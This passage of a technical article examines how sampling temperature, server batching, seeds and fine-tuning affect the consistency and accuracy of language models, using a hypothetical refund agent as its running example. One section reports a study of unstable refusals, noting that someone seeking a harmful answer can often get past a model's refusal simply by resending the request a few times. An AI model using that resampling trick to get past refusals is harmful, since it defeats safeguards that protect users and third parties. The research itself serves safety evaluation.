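All five models are now old, but two of the paper's other observations anticipated the later work. Longer outputs were less stable, and Llama-3-8B gave the same output every time when the researchers ran it on their own GPUs without the techniques that servers use to save time. They suspected that batching caused the variation on commercial servers, but couldn't inspect those servers. They also saw less variation after fine-tuning GPT-3.5, and guessed that this was because no other customers were sharing the fine-tuned model. Anyone who compares a fine-tuned model with a shared one should rule out this effect before attributing lower variation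 to the training.

In a more recent and better controlled measurement, Xin and colleagues had two models answer 1,319 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding at three levels of server load. In SGLang's default mode, the load changed the text of the answer on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but it changed the final answer on only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%). Each model's overall accuracy stayed within 0.3 points. If refund tickets behaved like these problems, a shop with 10,000 tickets a month would have roughly 120 to 250 whose outcome depended on how busy the server was, most of them probably close calls.

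Outputs can be even more consistent when the task has a fixed form. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about companies' annual filings, writing database queries in SQL, and writing client summaries in a set format. They ran each model on each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

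| Model | Questions on filings | SQL queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the first four models still wrote identical SQL every time, while their agreement on the filings fell to between 25% and 87.5%. This fits the temperature formula, because one next token is usually far more likely than the rest in a query, while a prose answer often has several likely next tokens.

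Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that inconsistency is a property of very large models and that banks should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work. The evidence for this is weak. The study included only one model above 100 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers. The models also differed in more than size, since the Qwen model ran on a local machine and others ran on IBM's cloud. The Feynman test produced 1,000 identical answers from a model about twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-OSS-120B itself is on vLLM's list of models verified with its batch-invariant mode. The serving software and the length of the reasoning are more likely causes than size. The perfect scores also come from only 16 runs each, and the lower bound of the paper's confidence interval for them is 81%.

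In the study's earlier runs, the program that fetched passages from the filings returned them in varying order, so the model wasn't getting the same input each time. The researchers had to keep that order constant as well as the temperature. A refund agent that looks up a customer's past purchases could have the same problem.

### Seeds, fingerprints and model updates

Some servers accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers used for sampling. At temperature zero the server doesn't sample randomly, so a seed can't remove the variation that rounding causes. At higher temperatures a seed makes the random numbers repeatable, but the same number can still select a different token if rounding has shifted the probabilities.

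A seed therefore makes sampling fully repeatable only when combined with batch invariance. According to vLLM's documentation, an example that combines the two at a temperature of 0.7 produces the same output every time, so an operator who controls the server doesn't need a low temperature for repeatability. But a seed doesn't improve robustness, because the same random draw can lead to a different decision when a customer words the request differently. A low temperature still helps with robustness if one option is much more probable than the others.

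Seeded modes can also fail to reproduce an answer. Xin and colleagues found that in SGLang's deterministic mode, a seeded answer changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. The answer stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling.

In its reference for OpenAI models on the Azure cloud service, Microsoft describes the seed as a beta feature with which the system makes a "best effort" to repeat its output, but doesn't guarantee determinism. It tells customers to watch the system fingerprint, a value returned with each response, for changes in the provider's backend. Outputs may differ when the fingerprint changes, and they may still differ when it stays the same, because server load can change.

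None of these settings helps if the provider replaces the model. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes a 2023 case in which Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A customer who sent the same prompts with the same settings in both months would have got much worse answers in June, even if the model was consistent within each month.

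A fault in the serving software can have a similar effect without any change to the model. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a September 2025 report in which Anthropic traced odd outputs from Claude to a wrongly compiled sampling program that malfunctioned only at certain batch sizes.

A shop can limit this risk by requesting a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, storing the fingerprint with each decision, and rerunning a set of saved tickets on a schedule. If it runs its own model, the weights stay the same until the shop replaces them, but upgrading the serving software can still change the outputs.

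### What exact repeatability is good for

Repeatability helps most directly with debugging. If a customer complains that the agent wrongly refused a request, an engineer can resend the request, see the same refusal, change one line of the instructions and know that any difference in the output comes from that line. Without repeatability, the fault may not reappear, or it may seem to go away for reasons unrelated to the change.

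Regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, become simpler for the same reason. The shop can store the agent's output on a few hundred tickets and check whether any of it changes after an update. If the outputs vary anyway, the test has to run each ticket several times and compare the agent's decisions instead of its exact wording.

Identical arithmetic also helps developers who fine-tune by reinforcement learning. The program that generates a model's answers and the program that updates its weights often compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which can ruin the training. In one run by Xin and colleagues, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 within about 200 steps under the default kernels. With identical arithmetic in both programs, the reward rose to 0.84.

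The case for exact replay in audits is more mixed. Khatchadourian and Franco note that a regulator may ask a bank to reproduce a decision months or years later. To replay the decision exactly, the bank would have to keep the same weights, software and type of GPU until then. A shop that only has to show what its agent did can store the ticket, the records the agent looked up and the decision. Replay is valuable when an outsider wants to check that a stored output came from the stated model.

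Exact repeatability does not make a model more accurate. In the test with 1,319 mathematics problems, SGLang's deterministic mode made Qwen3-30B write identical text at all three levels of load. The model's accuracy was 93.6%, about the same as in the default mode, and it got the same 84 problems wrong each time.

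## Experiments that vary the temperature

According to the calculations for the refund agent, a lower temperature should make its decisions much more consistent but change its accuracy only a little. Researchers can test this by running the same model on the same questions at several temperatures, with everything else fixed. For many current models, accuracy stays nearly the same at temperatures from 0 to 1. The main exceptions are some smaller models, which lose a lot of accuracy at higher temperatures, and some reasoning models, which get stuck in loops at very low temperatures.

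### Accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1

For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues wrote 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say 27 August. A model gets full credit only if it gives both dates. They ran four open-weight models at temperatures 0 and 1 with the same prompt, reasoning settings and output limit. The table shows how often each model gave every accepted answer, and how often it gave none of them or added a wrong one.

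| Model | All answers, T = 0 | All answers, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or about five questions. By comparison, more reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's share by 12.9 points.

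Individual answers can change even when the totals stay similar. In the earlier example with 100 types of ticket, the deterministic agent was barely more accurate than the one that sampled, but far more consistent. The statistical test that Pan and colleagues used checks whether changing the temperature turned more wrong answers right than right answers wrong. If 100 answers had changed in each direction, the test would have found no difference. Their result is good evidence that temperature hardly affects accuracy on questions like these, but it doesn't measure how repeatable the answers are.

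In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and repeatability of DeepSeek-V3.2 as it marked 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Across the three temperatures, its average error was 18.5% to 19.7% of the available marks when it had no solution to compare with, and 11.0% to 11.2% when it had the correct solution.

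Repeatability didn't get worse at the higher temperatures either. In five runs at temperature zero, between 89% and 93% of the answers received the same mark every time, depending on which solution the model had. At 0.4 and 0.8 the figure was between 91% and 97%. Most questions were worth only one or two marks and the model returned only a whole number, so a single token usually determined the mark. If one number is far more probable than the others, sampling will pick it nearly every time, and lowering the temperature can do little to improve repeatability.

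Essay marks were much less repeatable. Yeadon and colleagues had the same model mark 60 scripts of five short essays each, six times at temperature zero. No script received the same total in all six runs. The totals typically varied by about 3 marks out of 100, and some scripts varied by up to 15. A likely reason is that several marks are almost equally defensible for an essay, so their probabilities are nearly equal and small rounding differences can change which mark the model gives. The shop can probably expect the same effect. Temperature zero may not make the model repeatable when it decides whether a scratched kettle counts as faulty, because that decision is closer to marking an essay than to checking whether a request arrived within 30 days, which has one clear answer.

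In 2024, Renze and Guven found that temperature had little effect on problem solving, though the models they tested are now old. Some newer studies report a best temperature, but many of them are too small to identify one. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked at moderate temperatures and suggests that some randomness helps. The model got 49 of 156 answers right at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1. The gain over temperature 0 is therefore one answer, while the standard error for a sample this size is nearly 4 percentage points, or about six answers.

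A sweep needs far more samples to find the best temperature for a particular question. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) draws about 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four open-weight models on programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe. The standard error of each success rate is therefore at most 1.3 percentage points. The paper finds that the temperature ranges in which a model solves different questions efficiently typically overlap. If this also holds for refund tickets, the shop could use one temperature for all of them without losing much.

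### Models that lose accuracy at higher temperatures

Temperature has a large effect on some models. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the other seven lost at most 10.

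The lost accuracy came from answers that ran to the token limit or never stated a choice. Operators can handle these failures fairly easily, because a program can detect a missing decision and run the ticket again or pass it to staff. La Rosa found that top-p and similar settings improved accuracy mainly in models that a high temperature had damaged, and did nothing for the stable ones. La Rosa puts the usual default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so the losses at ordinary settings would be smaller than at 1.3.

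Other experiments also found that scores fell as the temperature rose, even below 1.0. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks at 12 temperatures from 0 to 1. The score of Ministral-3, which has 14 billion parameters, fell from 54% to 42% as the temperature rose. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, while the other models also declined when they answered without reasoning. The paper suggests that Google designed the Gemma models for high temperatures, but it didn't test this explanation.

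*Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely models' answers matched a reference at different temperatures. Most models' scores stayed within 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B, a small model from 2023, whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

The effect of temperature also depends on the structure of the task. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether Microsoft's Phi-4 model could write out nested expressions, such as formulas with brackets inside brackets, in a form from which the original could be recovered. The model's overall accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1. For expressions nested five levels deep, accuracy fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, but for those nested two levels deep it stayed between 53% and 63% throughout.

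This fits the earlier calculation, in which small chances of leaving the top path accumulated over 20 steps. A deeper expression has more places where one wrong token ruins the result, whereas an odd word usually does little harm in an essay or a customer reply. Code, database queries and long tool calls resemble the nested expressions, so a low temperature is most likely to improve accuracy on those tasks.

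A low temperature can be the wrong choice, however, when the operator wants a realistic spread of answers instead of one correct answer. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used models to simulate the people in nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models often reproduced the main effect but not the spread of human choices, and adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings brought the simulated spread closer to the human one. If a shop tests its refund agent on simulated customers that run at a very low temperature, those customers will probably sound too much alike, and the test will miss problems that real customers would expose.

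### Loops at very low temperatures

Greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself, a problem that Holtzman and colleagues described in 2019 and called degeneration. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model becomes even more likely to repeat it. Random sampling can eventually break the pattern by picking another token, but greedy decoding always picks the most likely one.

Suppose a model has reached a point where, at temperature 1, it has a 90% chance of repeating its last sentence and a 10% chance of moving on. If these probabilities stayed the same, it would have a 12% chance of still repeating itself after 20 rounds. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance would be 78%, and at 0.2 it would be over 99.9%. Real loops can be harder to leave because the probability of repeating may rise with every round.

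Reasoning models are especially prone to loops because they write a lot before answering and often return to earlier steps. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that every model it tested looped at low temperatures. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and most models looped more on harder competition problems. The largest differences were between distilled "student" models and the "teacher" models whose outputs they were trained on. With greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher hardly looped.

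The paper attributes part of this to small errors in what the model has learned, which tend to recur at later steps. Suppose a student model gives slightly too high a probability to writing "let me check that again". It will probably make the same error when it reaches a similar point later. At a higher temperature it would sometimes move on, but with greedy decoding it checks again every time.

If a strong teacher model can reason without looping at temperature zero, good reasoning doesn't seem to require randomness. The higher temperature makes up for a weakness in the student model, so better training might remove the need for it. Until then, the operator of a small distilled model has to choose between less randomness in its decisions and fewer loops.

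Loops can reduce accuracy considerably. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.6 on mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model trained by distillation, had average scores 12 to 18 points lower with greedy decoding, which made it repeat itself endlessly. For Qwen2.5-Math, which writes much shorter answers, the average scores differed by at most 1.7 points.

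Greedy decoding also made this second model's scores vary more between versions trained with different random seeds. The spread was 0.4 to 1.0 points at a temperature of 0.6, but 2.7 to 9.6 points with greedy decoding. Part of the increase is probably because the researchers sampled four answers per problem at 0.6 but only one with greedy decoding. However, averaging four independent answers would roughly halve the random variation, which is too little to explain the whole difference. An operator who retrained such a model and tested it with greedy decoding could easily mistake a change in looping for a change in ability.

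Several developers of reasoning models advise against very low temperatures. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek, OpenAI and the Qwen team recommend values usually between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops. Google gives similar advice for Gemini 3. The recommended settings that Pan and colleagues followed in their main experiment varied more. They used 1.0 for the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS models, 0.6 for the OLMo models, and 0 for Nemotron, Seed-OSS and the models they ran through an API.

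Their temperature comparison suggests that this advice matters less for newer, larger models on short questions. They counted unfinished responses as failures, so frequent loops at temperature zero would have raised the failure rate. The rate fell slightly for three of the four models and rose by 0.9 points for Gemma. However, their questions asked for facts, and loops are more common on hard problems that need long reasoning.

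The risk for a refund agent also depends on what happens when its output reaches the limit. If the agent returns no decision, the shop can send the ticket to staff. If the shop's code automatically retries with greedy decoding, the agent will probably loop again, so the retry should use a higher temperature.

### Refusing the same request every time

An agent also has to refuse consistently. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests make the same choice each time they get the same request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds at each. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests at each temperature whose five responses didn't all get the same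 label.

| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

On average, the share of mixed verdicts rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. For all four models, the share rose more between 0 and 0.3 than in either later step, so much of the consistency of temperature 0 is lost at a "low" temperature.

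Some of the variation at temperature zero comes from the servers and some from the labels. Llama produced the same text in all five runs for 73% of the requests, but Qwen2.5 did so for only 18%. Even when Qwen2.5's five texts were identical, Claude gave them mixed labels in 9 of 154 cases. The true figures at temperature zero are therefore somewhat lower than those in the table. Labelling noise would also affect the higher temperatures, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

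The unstable requests were mostly those on which the rules are unclear. In a closer analysis of Llama, Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses, across all temperatures, had the same label. Of the requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. He sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the pattern fits the mathematics: when two options are almost equally probable, the choice between them stays fairly random until the temperature is very low. In the refund example, the unstable tickets would probably be those the written policy covers vaguely. Clarifying the policy might help with these more than lowering the temperature would.

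Larsen also calculated how often a single run of Llama agreed with the majority verdict of all five runs at the same temperature. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures are slightly inflated, because the single run is one of the five that decide the verdict.

One test at temperature zero is enough only if the agent will also run at temperature zero. Llama gave mixed verdicts on 23.6% of the requests at temperature 1 and on only 5.1% at temperature zero, so at least 18.5% of the requests got five identical verdicts at zero but mixed verdicts at 1. A tester working at zero would have recorded a definite answer for each of these requests, and users at temperature 1 would sometimes have got a different one.

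Testing the refund agent at temperature zero could mislead its engineers in the same way. Suppose that at temperature 1 it wrongly grants 30% of late requests of a certain kind. If a single draw settles the decision, the agent refuses all of them at temperature zero, so it passes the test however often the engineers repeat it. If the shop then runs the agent at temperature 1, three in ten of these customers will get refunds that the policy forbids, and a customer who sends the request five times has an 83% chance of at least one refund. Testing at zero can also overstate the error rate. If the agent wrongly grants 60% of the requests at temperature 1, it will grant all of them at zero.

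In Larsen's data, the models complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1, when their individual decisions were least stable. The average compliance rate therefore wouldn't have revealed the instability. Larsen suggests that compliance was lowest at that temperature because the responses may have been too incoherent to count as help.

People who want a forbidden answer can exploit the instability by asking again. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of model and request (about 13% of the total) that produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. In half of them, an attacker would need about two attempts or fewer on average to get a harmful answer. Temperature zero mostly prevents this, but if the model's most probable response is to comply, it will comply on nearly every attempt.

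These results come from fairly small open-weight models, and no human checked the labels. A second judge model's labels matched Claude's on 89% of the responses from the two models that both judges labelled. The study is good evidence that a lower temperature makes refusals more repeatable in models of this size, but weaker evidence about how often a large commercial model would change its decision.

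### Rewording a request at temperature zero

Customers rarely send identical requests, so a shop needs its agent to be consistent across different wordings as well as across repeats of the same request. *RCScore* (2025) measured how much accuracy changes when the same task comes with instructions in different styles. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 3.3% and 10.0% on AIME competition problems depending on the style, and Qwen2.5-32B scored between 4.0% and 7.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Greedy decoding generally made the differences between styles smaller than at temperature 1 but didn't eliminate them.

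These examples are weak. If the AIME set had the usual 30 problems, the Llama model went from one correct answer to three. The GPQA scores are also far below the 25% that guessing would earn on the usual four-option version, so they may partly measure whether the model put its answer in the expected form. The more useful result is that the differences between styles shrank but remained across many models and tasks.

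The temperature formula explains why greedy decoding makes a model less sensitive to wording when the same decision is most probable under both wordings, and more sensitive when the most probable decision differs. Suppose a model gives "refund" a probability of 90% for one wording of a request and 70% for another. At temperature 1, customers who use different wordings have different chances of a refund, but with greedy decoding they always get one. Now suppose the probabilities are 52% and 48%. At temperature 1 the customers have almost the same chance, but with greedy decoding the first always gets a refund and the second never does.

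Wording doesn't always matter much for average accuracy. Pan and colleagues wrote each question in two forms, one that named the subject and one that described it. For example, one form named Mother Teresa and the other asked about the Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity. Across eight leading models, the average difference in accuracy was only 0.65 points, and four models did better with one form and four with the other. But this too compares totals, so many individual answers could still have changed. A shop could check for this by sending each saved ticket in several wordings and counting how often the decision changes.

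Changing the information a model receives can affect its output much more than changing the wording or temperature. When Yeadon and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a deliberately false solution, its marking error rose to between 35.8% and 36.9% of the available marks, about twice its error with no solution. The error was about the same at all three temperatures. In some cases, all five models in the wider study gave no marks to a fully correct answer because it didn't match the false solution. Similarly, a refund agent that reads a wrong delivery date from the shop's database would probably make the wrong decision at any temperature.

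### From short questions to longer jobs

Most of these experiments used short tasks with a single exchange. Pan and colleagues asked for answers of at most three sentences, Yeadon and colleagues asked for one whole number, and Larsen sent one request at a time and stopped each response at 512 tokens. None of these tests had the model look up an order, act on the result or deal with a customer who changed their mind.

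A small effect on each step can become larger over a whole job. An agent that has to get ten steps right in a row, and is right 99% of the time on each, completes the job about 90% of the time. If a change of temperature lowers its accuracy on each step to 98.5%, it completes the job only about 86% of the time. A difference of half a percentage point, which would be hard to detect in a test with 1,000 questions, could therefore make the shop's agent fail about 4 more jobs in every 100.

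This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake and that errors at different steps are independent. In practice, an agent may notice an error message and correct itself, or build on an early mistake and make every later step worse. Temperature could affect both, since a more random agent might make the first mistake more often but repeat a failed action less often. Single-question tests can't measure either effect, so the shop would need to run the complete agent many times at each setting.

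## Experiments that fine-tune a model for one task

Unlike lowering the temperature, fine-tuning can change which answer a model ranks first. It can also damage the model's skills outside the task. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning makes small models much more accurate on some narrow tasks. Few studies measure whether a fine-tuned model also gives the same answer more often.

### Training on examples

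For supervised fine-tuning of the refund agent, each example could pair a ticket, the order record and the policy with the correct tool call. The training program computes the probability the model gives to each token of the wanted output, given everything before it, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. It minimises this loss:

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

x is the input and yₜ is token number t of the wanted output. A token with a probability of 24.5% adds 1.41 to the loss, and one with a probability of 99.5% adds only 0.005, so training mostly changes the tokens that the model finds unlikely.

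*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) fine-tuned agents on successful dialogues, turning each agent turn into a separate training example. The input was the conversation up to that turn, and only the turn's own tokens counted towards the loss. The fine-tuned agents still repeated tool calls and invented parameters, especially when a service was unavailable or the customer sent incomplete messages. Successful dialogues probably contain few of these situations, so they offer little practice in handling them.

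### One refund decision before and after training

Suppose a customer asks for a refund 40 days after delivery and nothing is wrong with the item. The shop's policy is to refuse, but the model scores "refund" at 2, "refuse" at 1 and "hand over" at 0, as in the earlier example. Each training update on this ticket raises the score of "refuse" in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities. The table applies updates directly to the scores, with a step size of 1. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the model's weights, which also shifts the scores on similar tickets.

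| Model | Temperature | Refund | Refuse | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Untrained | 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| After one update | 1 | 36.2% | 55.1% | 8.7% |
| After five updates | 1 | 8.6% | 87.7% | 3.7% |
| Trained until "refuse" leads by 6 | 1 | 0.25% | 99.5% | 0.25% |

Lowering the temperature without training makes the wrong refund almost certain. After enough training, the agent refuses in 199 of 200 runs even at temperature 1. A lower temperature helps once training has given "refuse" the top score. After a single update, lowering it to 0.2 would raise the share of refusals from 55% to 89%.

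On tickets the model already decides correctly, fine-tuning and lowering the temperature have much the same effect. If training triples every gap between the scores, the resulting probabilities are the same as those from cutting the temperature to a third of its value.

However, training also copies inconsistencies in the examples. If staff wrongly granted 10% of late requests like this one, the loss is lowest when the model also grants 10% of them, so at temperature 1 it would be wrong in one run in ten. A temperature of 0.2 would nearly eliminate these errors because the correct decision is still the most common one. If staff wrongly granted most of these requests, the model would learn the wrong rule, and a low temperature would make it follow that rule every time.

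### Training a small part of the model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of the model's matrices, the large tables of numbers that hold its weights:

W′ = W + (α / r) B A

W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses, and α controls the size of the addition. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

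If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 32, A and B together contain 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. In a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, adapting four such matrices per layer means training about 34 million parameters, roughly 0.5% of the total. A shop can store the addition, called an adapter, as a small separate file and remove it to restore the original model.

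Training fewer parameters doesn't necessarily give worse results. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, using three public datasets of tool calls. LoRA scored higher on all three (88.0% vs. 80.4%, 30.4% vs. 22.8% and 47.6% vs. 44.1%). They think LoRA better preserves what the model could already do. They made this comparison at only one model size.

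### Training against a grader

Reinforcement fine-tuning can train a model without written answers to imitate, as long as a program can score the model's output. In GRPO, the method Laskar and colleagues used, the model makes several attempts at the same input, eight in their case, and the program scores each one. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

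Their grader weighted a valid format at 0.2, the correct tool name at 0.3 and correct arguments at 0.5. It gave partial credit when some arguments were right, deducted points for unnecessary ones and rewarded the model for not calling a tool when none was needed. A refund agent that chose the right tool but entered the wrong sum would therefore earn some reward, which it could increase with further training.

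This method can only reinforce decisions that the model sometimes makes. Suppose the grader scores a refusal of the late request as 1 and anything else as 0. If the model refuses 24.5% of the time, about 11% of its groups of eight contain no refusal. All eight scores are then equal, and the model learns nothing from the group. If it refuses only 1% of the time, 92% of the groups contain no refusal. Supervised examples don't have this problem because the developer supplies the refusal. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds, so *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) speeds up training by skipping inputs that the model has recently solved on every attempt.

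Laskar and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning with LoRA usually worked best on tasks that resemble the training data. It was the best method in 15 of 18 combinations of six model sizes and three datasets. GRPO was best in two, and supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO was best in one. When the test came from a different dataset, GRPO won 29 of 54 comparisons, but its average lead over supervised fine-tuning was less than one percentage point. GRPO also used much more computation per example. A business with reliable past decisions to train on would do better to start with supervised fine-tuning.

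### Learning from a larger model

Distillation uses a large model's outputs as training examples for a smaller one. The shop could have a strong model decide several thousand tickets, discard the decisions that staff reject, and fine-tune a small model on the rest. This saves the work of writing examples, but the small model will copy any consistent error that staff miss.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that their distilled 4-billion-parameter agent model beat eight open models of comparable size on a test of tool use under a written policy. They are promoting a chip designed for such models, so this is a developer's claim about its own product. They also compare their model only with others of its size.

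### Loss of entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is zero if one token has all the probability. In the refund example, it falls from 0.83 before training to 0.03 once "refuse" leads by 6.

Reinforcement fine-tuning often lowers entropy because it keeps raising the probability of successful outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. It treats this as a failure because an agent that stops trying alternatives can't discover better ones. A finished refund agent should have low entropy when it makes its decision. But if entropy falls too early in training, the agent may settle on a wrong decision before it has tried the right one often enough to learn it.

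Much of the loss of entropy seems to come from continuing to train on tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly. *UloRL* (2025) excluded tokens in successful outputs that already had a probability above 99%. Entropy then rose during training in all three models tested, whereas it gradually fell when those tokens were kept. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that blocking the updates that lower entropy made entropy rise uncontrollably.

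Developers can influence how much randomness a model keeps by changing the limit on how far each training update can raise a token's probability. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that entropy collapsed under the standard limit and steadily increased under a looser one. It also reports that at most of the positions where training barely changed the probabilities, the model was already fairly certain.

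The effect of supervised fine-tuning is less uniform. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the entropy of a Llama model after several kinds of supervised training and found modest differences that varied between benchmarks, so an operator can't assume that a fine-tuned model is less random. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the operator can check how much probability the model puts on the decision it chose.

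### The case for small specialised models

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models can do most of the work inside agents. They call a model small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Belcak and colleagues mainly argue that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do. Its instructions and tools restrict it to a few repetitive tasks, so a small model trained on those tasks should be good enough. The program that reads the agent's output also needs only one format, and a model trained on that format should make fewer formatting errors. Small models cost less to run and retrain, and the agent's logs supply training data. For work that needs open conversation or general reasoning, the researchers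 recommend combining small models with large ones.

This is a position paper, and its evidence is mostly published scores. For example, it cites xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model that outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling. The example shows that specialisation can outweigh size, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are now old, so it doesn't show how a small model compares with a leading one in late 2026.

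Belcak and colleagues also address the objection that a larger model of the same generation will always do better, even on a narrow task, because it understands language more generally. They answer that the studies behind this view keep the model's design fixed and do not account for fine-tuning. They add that a small model can use more computation on each answer, and that agents usually break their work into steps too simple to need broad understanding.

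These replies show that a small model may be good enough, but not that it will be better than a large one, because the operator could fine-tune the large model too. To choose between them, the operator needs to know how much less accurate the small model is after both have had the same training.

### Small and large models with the same training

Laskar and colleagues tested every model on 1,000 unseen examples from each dataset and counted an answer as correct only if it reproduced all the expected tool calls. xLAM consists of single requests, many of which need several calls. ToolACE and Glaive also contain conversations, and often the right response is to make no call. The table compares their smallest and largest models before and after supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset as the test.

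| Model | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 66.0% | 19.9% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 85.6% | 26.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 78.3% | 28.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 32.9% | 46.9% |

On xLAM, the fine-tuned small model clearly beat a model more than 50 times its size that had not been fine-tuned. The two were level on Glaive, and the large model was ahead by 2.5 points on ToolACE, little more than the sampling error. Belcak and colleagues are therefore right that fine-tuning can make up for a large difference in size.

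The objection also holds, because the fine-tuned large model beat the small one on all three datasets, though the size of its lead depended on the task. Fine-tuning both models cut the lead from 12.3 to 3.1 points on xLAM, but only from 8.6 to 6.9 on ToolACE. A shop can expect to lose less by choosing a small model if its tickets are simple, self-contained requests than if its agent has to judge from a conversation whether to act at all.

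Scores on the last two datasets stayed low whatever the researchers did, so even a fine-tuned model may be far from reliable. Some of the failures may be reasonable calls that didn't match the expected one. All the models came from one family. The researchers ran them at temperature zero, so the results don't show how often a fine-tuned model would change its answer.

### Longer jobs and larger models

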